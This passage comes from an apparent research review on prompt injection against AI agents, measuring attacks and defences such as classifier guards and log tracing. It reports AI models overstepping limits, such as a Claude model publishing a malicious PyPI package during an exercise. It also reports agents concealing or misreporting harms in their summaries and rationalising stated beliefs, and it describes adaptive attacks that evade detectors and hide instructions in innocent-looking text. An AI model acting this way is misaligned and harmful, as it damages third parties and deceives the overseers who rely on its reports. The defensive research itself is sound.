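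Agents can also follow part of an injection. *INFUSE* scored runs with both a model judge and code that checked for specific damage. In about 77% of the cases where the two disagreed, the judge found that the injection had influenced the agent's actions, but the code found no completed harm. This figure covers only the disagreements, so it doesn't show how common partial compliance is overall.

Many of the agents that obeyed may not have suspected anything. GPT-5 followed the injection in 26.3% of its *INFUSE* runs, often because it took the injected instruction for a necessary step in the job, and it completed the user's task in 94.3%. The way an instruction arrives can also make agents much more likely to follow it without suspicion. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removed one necessary detail from each user's request, so that the agent had to ask for it, and put the injection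 in the reply. Attack success against OpenAI's o3 rose from 1.8% to 34.0%, and most of the increase across models came from placing the injection in that reply. An agent expects the answer to its own question to contain something it should act on. Attack success rates therefore don't measure how often agents notice an injection and follow it anyway.

### Suspecting that nothing is real

Suspecting a trap can make an agent more cautious, but an agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may go ahead because it expects no one to be harmed. Anthropic examined this in its 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The incidents involved no planted injection. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

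In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to find a secret on a fictional company's computer and decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It remarked that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but then it concluded that the internet was probably simulated and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed.

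Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps.

Anthropic then edited the record and reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, that much added doubt should have made attacks less frequent. The model stopped uploading the package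 by its original route only when a line was added stating outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

Mythos 5 thus acted as though it could continue unless it had proof that the harm was real. A sincere belief that nothing was at stake might excuse some of its actions, but not those it took after admitting that the target could be real.

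Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because it wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It assumed this partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that no one had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

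### Why a warning may not stop the action

One explanation is that agents proceed because they are focused on completing the task. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits into Mythos 5's transcript shortly before harmful actions and measured how often the model stopped.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stopped | 90% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 0% |

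The user's reminder lost more than half of its effect within three of the model's turns. An agent's own warning might lose its effect in the same way if the agent keeps working after writing it, though Anthropic tested only reminders from the user.

A second model, which Anthropic had not released, attacked other companies' systems after its target had shut down. Anthropic reran the exercise and told the model it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always gave up within four turns of losing its target. This is good evidence that much of its earlier behaviour came from having an impossible task and no accepted way to quit.

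Alternatively, the remark may have no influence on the action. Wen and colleagues found that registering an attack and committing to comply are separate processes inside some models, and writing a warning could likewise be separate from deciding to act. Anthropic tested this by changing the unreleased model's reasoning at the point where it had seen a real company's name. The model backed off within ten turns in 5.5% of reruns with no change, 14% with a neutral sentence inserted, 100% with a sentence stating that the target was real, and 0% with a sentence stating that the target was simulated.

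A remark in the reasoning can therefore control what an agent does. But Anthropic inserted a firm statement, whereas the warnings that agents write for themselves are often hedged, which leaves them free to decide either way. Opus 4.7, for example, commented that a possible honeypot was worth probing.

An agent may also adjust its stated beliefs to suit what it is already doing. Anthropic once asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. Asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. Across many such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions 7% of the time. It admitted possible harm twice as often when told that its operators would not read the answer (27% against 13%).

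The absence of any penalty is enough to explain much of the Honeyquest result. In the Mythos 5 incident, the drive to complete the task and biased reasoning fit the evidence better than a sincere belief that nothing was at stake. No one has run the equivalent experiment on the older Sonnet model that flagged an injection and then obeyed it, so it is unclear whether its own warning had any effect.

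## What recognition after the act can and cannot repair

An agent's warning can be useful even if it does not change what the agent does, because a person or another program may read it and step in. If the warning comes after the harmful action, they can only limit or repair the damage. How much they can repair depends mainly on whether the action is reversible and whether the warning is accurate.

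### What a late warning leaves in place

A warning after the act can't take back a request the agent has sent or text a reader has already seen. It also doesn't remove the injected instructions from the agent's context.

Some actions can be reversed, but usually only if someone prepared for it. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, saves the state before any destructive action so that the system can restore it if a later check finds a problem. This works for files and databases that the system controls but may not work for effects outside it, so the design requires human approval before irreversible external actions. STRATUS, one of the systems reviewed in *POLAR* (2026), keeps a stack of the actions it has taken so that a dedicated undo agent can reverse them.

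Recovery can be difficult even for ordinary files. In controlled experiments, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on what state the system had saved and what had changed since. They also rated the reversibility of 536 tools that agents can call. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their rating differed from the tool's own label. Their ratings are drafts, so the labels aren't necessarily wrong, but developers can't safely rely on a label to tell whether an action is reversible.

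Agents that keep a long-term memory are especially hard to repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that rollback was their rarest capability. Most keep no usable record of which actions followed from which memory, so an operator who discovers a poisoned memory cannot tell exactly what needs fixing.

Checking a result afterwards can repeat the harm. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user wanted Python advice from a web page that contained an injected instruction to delete a file. One subagent read the page and deleted the file. A second subagent, assigned to verify the first one's work, fetched the same page and also followed the instruction. The final answer summarised the page without mentioning the deletion, and the file stayed missing.

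### How much harm a late flag can remove

Suppose 100 hijacked runs each do the same amount of harm, and the agent flags 80 of them straight after the first harmful action. If the first action does 60% of the harm and is irreversible, the flags can remove at most

80% × 40% = 32%

of the total. Of the remaining 68%, 48 points come from first actions in the flagged runs and 20 from the runs that the agent never flagged. Even 32% assumes that someone sees every flag and stops the agent before its next action. If the flag comes only in the final reply, the later actions have run too, and it removes nothing unless someone can undo them.

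More generally, let r be the share of runs flagged, f the share of the harm that the first action does, and u the share of that first harm that someone can undo. Then

maximum harm removed = r × [(1 − f) + f × u]

With f at 60%, the results are as follows.

| Share of the first action's harm that is reversible | 80% of runs flagged | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 40% |
| Half | 56% | 70% |
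| All | 80% | 100% |

If the first action is irreversible, raising the flag rate from 80% to 100% reduces harm by only 8 percentage points, while making half of that action's harm reversible reduces it by 24. Earlier recognition often helps more than either change. Stopping 40% of runs before the first action removes as much harm as flagging every run just after an irreversible first action.

These numbers are invented, and f varies widely between attacks. If an agent sends a stranger a file of passwords, nearly all the harm may come from that one action. If f is 95% and the action can't be undone, flagging 80% of runs removes at most 4% of the harm. If an agent sends a scam to everyone in an address book, the first message may do 1% of the harm, so flagging 80% of runs could remove 79% of it.

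### Stopping the rest of an attack

Recognising an attack after acting on it is most useful when much of the attack is still to come. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* tested agents in folders containing a planted file with the same name as a standard Python module. Python could load this file in place of the real module and run its payload. The payload ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 45 of those it ran again at a later step. An agent that noticed the first run could have prevented the repeats by running its code outside the folder.

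Other programs can also use what they learn after a tool call. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, describes a defence that searches tool output for passwords, suspicious commands and similar material. The defence removes sensitive content and keeps the evidence for later decisions in the same session. The call has already run by then, but the defence may check the next one more strictly.

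An alert can also cut off an attacker's access. Ghifiardi tested this in the cloud by connecting a real honeypot to the server that held the protected records. The server at first accepted the attacking client's valid key. When the client logged in to the honeypot, the alert made the server revoke the client's access. The server refused the same key within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version of the server took at most 266 milliseconds. Each figure comes from a single measurement, so they give little indication of how much the delay would vary.

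In a separate test with several attacking agents, the server revoked access for three of them as soon as they used a canary credential, 39 to 59 seconds after it had served them the bait. It then denied their next 58 requests without affecting the other agents. Revocation can't recover anything taken before the alert.

A honeypot alert is also easier to trust than an agent's own warning. Ghifiardi's server accepted alerts only from the honeypot's verified address and rejected a forged one from the attacker. An agent that has read an injection has no comparable protection, because the attacker's text is in its context and might suppress a genuine warning or provoke a false one. If such warnings automatically revoked access, an attacker could use them to lock out legitimate agents. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block in these tests, partly because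 legitimate agents can also act on a lure.

### Tracing an attack through the log

After an attack, an operator needs to know where it entered and which actions to reverse. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small model to work this out from the log of a run. It judges whether the agent was hijacked and gives every step one of four labels:

- benign, if the step serves the user's task
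- injection point, if the tool result contains an injection that the agent later obeys
- hijacked, if the action serves the attacker
- failed injection, if the step contains an injection that the agent resists

DriftNet uses an existing text model to turn each step into a list of 768 numbers. It adds four more that describe whether the agent's action involves email addresses or links unfamiliar to the user. A network with fewer than two million parameters then processes all the steps together, so it can connect a suspicious payment to an email the agent read several steps earlier.

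Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested it on 1,722 simulated runs, using kinds of task that were absent from the training data.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hijacked runs flagged | 763 of 775 (98.5%) |
| Runs with a resisted attack wrongly flagged | 0 of 218 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking runs wrongly flagged | 6 of 204 (2.9%) |
| Ordinary runs wrongly flagged | 8 of 525 (1.5%) |
| Hijacked runs with the injection point located exactly | 98.7% |
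| Average overlap between predicted and true hijacked steps | 0.979 |

The overlap is the number of steps that were both hijacked and marked by DriftNet, divided by the number that were hijacked, marked or both. If steps 4, 5 and 6 were hijacked and DriftNet marked only 4 and 5, the overlap would be 2/3.

The order of the steps seems to matter a lot. A simpler classifier, which used six surface features such as the number of suspicious keywords, caught 90% of the runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker until the end. It caught only 11% of the runs in which the agent obeyed for one or two steps and then returned to its task, while DriftNet caught 98.6% of them.

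One language model generated all the runs, none longer than 11 steps, and nobody tried to design attacks that DriftNet would miss. Each run also has a fictional user with named contacts, and these identities alone are enough to predict with 86.9% accuracy whether a run was hijacked. DriftNet may have used them to judge whole runs, though they can't explain how it locates individual steps within a run.

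False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer than in the test. If one run in 1,000 were hijacked and the error rates stayed the same, DriftNet would correctly flag about 98 hijacked runs in 100,000 and wrongly flag about 1,500 ordinary ones. An investigator could use the flags to decide which logs to read first, but if access were revoked automatically, most of the agents losing it would not have been hijacked.

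DriftNet doesn't block actions. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on a log as it grows, but they expect it to identify the injection point only after the first hijacked action.

### Whether the agent's own account is reliable

A user who never reads the log depends on what the agent reports. In the module-shadowing trials, the payload executed in 62 runs, and 49 of those ended without any mention of the security problem. The other 13 final reports mentioned it, but three of them denied that the payload had run, including one from a trial in which it had run 19 times. If agents flagged only 21% of hijacked runs (13 of 62), the limit calculated earlier would fall from 32% to about 8%.

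In 28 of the 62 runs, the agent explicitly recognised at some point how the planted file worked, but in at least 15 of those it left the problem out of its report. In 18 of the 28, it recognised this only after the step in which the payload first ran. Some omissions may have been innocent, since the payload only wrote a harmless marker file and the user had asked about something else.

In 10 of the 62 runs, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker file, so inspecting the folder afterwards would not have settled whether the payload had run. The researchers could still tell that it had, because a monitor outside the agent's environment had recorded every change.

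An attacker can also try to make the agent keep quiet about what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, an injected marketing email made the agent mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary.

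There were 8,648 successful attacks, with success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply met the conditions for concealment. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met those conditions in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 rarely took the harmful action, and when it did, its reply met the conditions about 24% of the time.

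These figures don't show how often a hijacked agent would hide an attack by itself, because the participants wrote their injections to achieve concealment and saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading the success rates as real-world risks, since participants could see the conversation in advance and most of the models ran without reasoning. The models are also old now, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Still, the results show that a reassuring summary is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the only successful attack on a frontier model was also concealed. The agent sent the data out and reported only that the user's task had succeeded.

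A reply can also look safe because it contains a refusal. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, asked seven small open models to use a given web page for a harmful purpose. When a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. *Mind the GAP* (2026) had already found this kind of mismatch between words and actions in every model it tested. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models with tools acted unsafely on up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

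These experiments tested harmful requests from users, not injections, but a closing warning about an injection could mislead a grader in the same way unless the grader also checked the tool-call log.

Asking the agent whether anything went wrong might reveal more, but the evidence on how honestly models answer such questions is still preliminary, and the agent would answer with the payload still in its context. Having a second agent investigate creates another risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which examines how to report security incidents involving agents, notes that attackers could exploit the agents that write or analyse the reports. It describes the completeness and reliability of such reports as an open research problem.

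### Withdrawing an answer before anyone reads it

If the harm is in the reply itself, a model may be able to notice it while writing and withdraw the text. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to do this by writing a special reset marker. The service then discards everything before the marker and returns what comes after.

The models first learned from examples in which a partly written unsafe answer was followed by the marker and a safe answer. In a second stage, they learned from pairs of answers in which the one that reset was labelled better if the first attempt was unsafe and worse if it was safe. Llama-3-8B reset in 0.2% of its answers to the safety test prompts after the first stage and in 49.9% after the second. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 5.3% with ordinary training to 1.5%.

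The method also helped against attackers who knew about it. An attack designed to stop the model from resetting succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 73% against the ordinary model. Another attack succeeded 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of their models came close to adequate protection. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer on average for the first usable word, partly because the models sometimes discarded safe text.

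The discarded text disappears from the answer but stays in the model's context. Zhang and colleagues think this may help the model write a safer second attempt. With a prompt injection, keeping the text could be a disadvantage because the payload might still influence what the model does next.

Later methods discard less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets a model return to any point in its answer and replace only the harmful part. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, trained models to state how many tokens to remove. The training rewarded safe answers and successful corrections, and penalised unnecessary deletions. On a set of harmful requests, the resulting models gave unsafe answers 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 14% to 17% for models that learned to backtrack from examples alone. When the researchers stopped one of their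 models from backtracking, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 18%.

The model writes an instruction to delete, and a separate program removes the text before the user sees it. Sel and colleagues propose keeping a small buffer of unshown text so that this works while an answer is streaming. If the buffer holds 50 tokens and the model's instruction covers 80, the user may already have seen the first 30 of those. The program could erase them from the screen, but it couldn't undo anything the user, or another program receiving the text, had already done with them.

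The same limit applies to tool calls. A model could withdraw a call that the surrounding program has not yet carried out, but not a payment that has gone through. These three studies trained models to correct harmful text, and their tests don't show whether a model would withdraw a tool call after recognising an injection.

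## Guards that check content before the model reads it

An agent can't obey or repeat a payload that never enters its context. A guard that screens tool results before the model reads them could prevent harms that a late warning does not undo, without relying on the agent's judgement. However, the guard has to detect the payload on its own, usually with far less computing power than the agent.

### Between the tool and the context

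When a tool returns a web page or an email, the program around the model gives the text to the guard before adding it to the prompt. Some guards also receive the user's request, which helps them judge whether an instruction in the text is part of the task. The guard then passes the text on unchanged, withholds it, or returns a cleaned version.

The tool has already run by the time the guard checks its output. That rarely matters if the tool only fetched a public page, but the guard can't undo a request that sent private data to a stranger.

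The guard also has to finish its check before the model starts its next output. Agents sometimes obey an injection in the same step in which they read it, and in those cases a verdict one step later would come too late to prevent the action.

### Blocking and parallel checks

Developers can make the agent wait for a check or run both at once. The Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, allows either. According to the toolkit's *Guardrails* guide, checks on the user's input run in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools when the check finds a problem. If the developer turns parallel running off, the model doesn't start until the check has passed. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the current documentation, recommends the blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and the parallel mode when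 speed matters more.

Neither mode does much against an indirect injection. These input checks cover only what the user first typed, and only for the first agent in a chain, so they never check a web page that arrives at the third step. The toolkit has separate tool guardrails that can run after a tool returns and either replace its output with a rejection message or halt the run. But these work only on tools that the developer has defined as functions, not on the tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in ones for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. A developer could easily switch on a blocking guardrail and still leave the main route for injections unscreened.

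Running the guard in parallel with the model could be safe if the program held back every tool call and all visible text until the check had finished. The user would notice no delay on clean pages if, for example, the guard took half a second and the model took three seconds to write its next tool call. If the guard raised an alarm, the program would have to discard what the model had written and remove the page from the context before starting again.

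### Trained classifiers

The most common guard is a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely each text is to contain an injection. Developers often choose one by its score on a public benchmark. Liu (2026) examined how well those scores predict performance on the text that agents actually receive, in *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without running any model, which gave 339 tool outputs that were certain to be clean, meaning free of injections. The same method produced 1,533 clean outputs from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Liu then planted known attacks in both environments and added a third test set, BIPIA, an older collection of injections in emails, tables and answers about code. The study covered fifteen classifiers and two general-purpose models acting as judges. The judges also received the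 user's request.

The table shows selected results in percent. The two false-alarm columns use each classifier's standard threshold. The three detection columns use a threshold at which the classifier flags 1% of the clean texts in that test set.

| Guard | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
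| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | not given | not given | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

False alarms add up over a task. Liu counted a task as blocked if the guard flagged any of its outputs, and the AgentDojo tasks had 3.5 outputs on average. If alarms were independent, a false alarm rate of 30.1% per output would block

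1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5 = 71%

of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2. By the same arithmetic, an agent that reads 100 outputs would meet at least one false alarm in 63% of its tasks even at a rate of 1%. The flagged text needn't look like an attack at all. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change.

PIGuard's results also show that a benchmark score can be misleading. It was the best of the fifteen guards on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, so the BIPIA test resembled its training. Having seen an attack's wording in training helped much less. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 and 55.8% of the outputs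 containing one of the other nine. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched parts of its training data and found no overlap with the attacks in the test.

A guard's false alarm rate can also depend on how its input is labelled. Sheltron lets the developer declare where a text came from. It wrongly flagged 85.6% of clean τ-bench outputs when they had a generic label, but only 4.4% when they were labelled as tool results.

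Nearly all the guards had trouble with injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task. Only PIGuard caught more than 39% of those in BIPIA. A plain lure, such as a password that looks leaked, should be even harder for these classifiers because it contains no instruction to detect.

### Injections from real websites

Researchers write most test injections themselves, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected most of those in *BrowseSafe++* from live websites that a browser agent had visited. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy, left the injections unchanged and made a copy of every page without the injection. A classifier therefore couldn't score well just by learning which kinds of page tend to contain attacks. Relying on the kind of page is also a weakness of probes of hidden states.

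They trained a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters on some of the pairs and compared it with much larger models that were only prompted to detect injections. The table gives results for pages in HTML. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates, using the fact that half of the test pages had injections.

| Guard | Injected pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
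|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (0.8B) | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

Prompting a large model therefore does not replace training on the task. The small classifier also cost only about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. However, it trained on pages from the same collection as the test, as PIGuard did with BIPIA, so its lead may be smaller on pages from other sources. Its false alarm rate rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

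Safety training can make a model refuse to check content. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25% to 30% of the pages. It flagged 6.5% of the clean HTML pages it did classify, but its false-alarm rate on clean HTML pages was 23.6% when refusals counted as alarms. A developer who uses such a model as a guard has to decide how to treat refusals. If the guard lets refused pages through, attackers could get past it by provoking a refusal.

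The strongest argument for a separate guard in *BrowseSafe++* comes from a test in which 15 models carried out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and, separately, classified those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when detection was its only job. A separate call to the model, made before the agent reads the page, could therefore catch some injections that the agent would otherwise follow. It would also produce the false alarms shown in the table.

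### Cleaning or marking the text

If a guard withholds a whole page because of one sentence, the user loses everything else on it. A guard can instead use a second model to find the injected instructions, delete them and return the rest, so that a false alarm removes only a passage. But the second model has to find where the instruction begins and ends, and it may leave part of the attack or remove something the user needed. It also reads the attacker's text itself, so it could follow the injection instead of deleting it.

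Marking untrusted text takes fewer resources than removing it. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text and tells the model to treat them differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. With both techniques, the payload still enters the context and the agent decides what to do with it, so they are more aids to the agent's judgement than guards.

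*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on AgentDojo. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but when the researchers let the attacker revise its wording, the rate rose above 95% against both methods. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues found could explain this, since an attacker who can imitate the right style may not need to get around the markers.

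### Attackers who adapt to the guard

The same study attacked four detectors that screen outside text before the agent reads it. An automated search proposed an injection, ran it against the guarded agent, and used the outcome and the detector's confidence score to improve the next attempt. An attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and hijacked the agent. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against detectors from Protect AI and Meta and against Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

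The search had an advantage over a real attacker, who can't normally see a live guard's confidence score. But three of the four detectors are free to download, so an attacker could practise on a private copy. People also succeeded without automated search in a competition with more than 500 participants, where Nasr and colleagues collected 123 successful injections even under the strictest detector setting. The agents were 2025 models, and a current one might resist some injections that get past its guard.

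Neither adding more detectors nor hiding information from the attacker solved the problem. A method called Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the text being inspected. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably redirected it, so Data Sentinel flags the text. The researchers trained an attacker that got past this check every time, using text that redefined the original task without openly replacing it.

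Liu tested only fixed attacks, so he describes his detection rates as upper bounds. Horizon-Labs may be much better than the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke, but its 82% on AgentDojo doesn't show how it would do against someone trying to defeat it.

Many of the successful injections did not look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a routine step under a company policy. In its March 2026 post on prompt injection, OpenAI argues that guards that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks like this, and that detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A guard that receives the user's request can check whether the text asks for something unrelated, but the text doesn't show whether the company has such a policy. Lowering the threshold for flagging text would catch more of these messages,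 but also many genuine ones.

This is a good argument against relying on screening alone, but not against using it at all. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and most injections on real websites seem to be unsophisticated. In *BrowseSafe++*, such injections in their original wording succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against each of seven unguarded agents. After up to 64 attempts with revisions, the rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

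### What a weaker guard cannot read

A guard has to check every tool output, so developers want it to be small and fast. An attacker can exploit this by writing text that takes more computation to read than the guard has available. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to prove that no fast filter can protect every possible model.

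The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that anyone can open after a set amount of computation but nobody can open much sooner, even with many computers working in parallel. In a version from 1996, the solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

by starting with a number r and squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The maker of the puzzle chose n as the product of two primes, p and q, and can use them as a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The maker reduces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modulo 6 × 10 = 60, which gives 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 directly. With a realistic n, nobody else can find p and q in reasonable time, and the maker can set t as high as necessary.

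Suppose t is more time than the guard has but no more than the model has. The model can then read an instruction locked this way, but the guard can't. The guard might still be suspicious of a block of meaningless characters, so the proof also disguises it. A program that writes varied, innocent text makes many random choices between words. A locked message looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so it can replace those random choices. The result reads like innocent text, and a guard without the time to solve the puzzle can't reliably tell the difference, so if it lets innocent text through, it must also let the attack through.

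For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make it produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than that model can tell the two sources apart.

The model in this theorem extracts hidden puzzles from its input, solves them and carries out what it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. The theorem rules out a filter that works for every model, but it doesn't show that filters must fail for the agents in use today. An ordinary agent usually needs some hint that a text is encoded, and a guard can look for that hint.

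Ball and colleagues assume that the guard is weaker than the model, reasoning that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could simply use the filter in its place. That makes sense in their setting, where the model itself is suspect. But with prompt injection, the operator generally trusts the model and distrusts the text, so a second copy of the agent's model could reasonably serve as the guard. This would close the gap in computing power, but it would cost much more, and the same text might fool both copies.

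A filter that rewrites text faces a similar limit. Ball and colleagues connect this limit to watermarks, hidden statistical marks that show which model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide an instruction that survives a filter limited to those edits. They also prove that checking a model's answers can be infeasible, even for a filter that runs longer than the model, when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful.

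In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed on several commercial chat services that a lightweight guard can miss harmful requests that the main model can read.

Tools that scan files before an agent uses them also have this gap. Chen, Chen and Yu ran two scanners on the 139 skill files from their encoded-injection experiment. Cisco's AI Skill Scanner flagged 6 files with one layer of encoding (4.32%) and 4 with two layers (2.88%). SkillRisk flagged none. The researchers did not establish that the payload triggered Cisco's alarms, so these may be false alarms about something else in the files. They tested only one configuration of each scanner, and another might do better. But this attack is particularly difficult for a scanner that examines files one at a time, because the ciphertext is in one skill and the means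 of decoding it are in another.

### Why most alarms are false

As with DriftNet, even an accurate guard raises mostly false alarms if injections are rare. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a guard catches 95% of injected pages and flags 1% of clean ones. Out of a million pages, 100 are injected and 999,900 are clean. The guard flags 95 of the injected pages and 9,999 of the clean ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

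95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Catching every injection would raise this only to 0.99%. The false alarm rate and the frequency of attacks matter much more.

| Share of pages with an injection | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |

If one page in 10,000 is injected, the false alarm rate would have to be just under 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. None of the tests above could demonstrate a rate that low. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 clean outputs with no false alarms.

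*BrowseSafe++* started with about 1.09 million different pages flagged by a deployed browser agent's classifier or a list of suspicious phrases. Three large models then voted twice each on whether a page really contained an injection. Only 5.3% of the pages received at least four of the six votes, which suggests that most of what such systems flag is harmless. The 5.3% isn't the accuracy of any one guard, because the voters could have made mistakes and the sample mixed two ways of picking pages.

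How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged pages. If the guard withholds them, the user in the example loses 1% of pages, which may be tolerable when other pages hold the same information. If every alarm goes to a person, someone has to review about 10,100 pages to find 95 attacks, and a reviewer who has seen a hundred false alarms in a row may well approve the next page without reading it. The frequency of attacks also varies, because an attacker targeting a particular company can send its agents far more than one injection in 10,000 messages.

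### Decoding, quarantine and screening again

A guard can do some of the decoding itself when a payload is encoded. Base64 can be reversed in one operation, and a Caesar cipher has only 25 possible shifts, so a program can try every shift and pass any readable result to the classifier. If the decoded text contains another code, the program can repeat the process up to a fixed number of times. This might have exposed the intermediate note in the two-layer skill files, and that note was sometimes enough for Qwen3.8-27B to recognise the attack.

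The guard will not be able to undo strong encryption, and an attacker can always invent a code the guard wasn't built to decode. But the guard can often detect an unreadable block that comes with directions for decoding it. It can then quarantine the block by storing it outside the context and leaving a short notice in its place. On the invented page about a software update, this would lead to the safest of the three outcomes described earlier, whether or not the agent was suspicious.

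Quarantine is also less drastic than blocking, since the user can ask for the passage if the task needs it. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to debug a decoding function wants the combination of ciphertext and instructions that the guard holds back. A disguise like the one in Ball and colleagues' proof would defeat quarantine, because the page would have no unreadable block.

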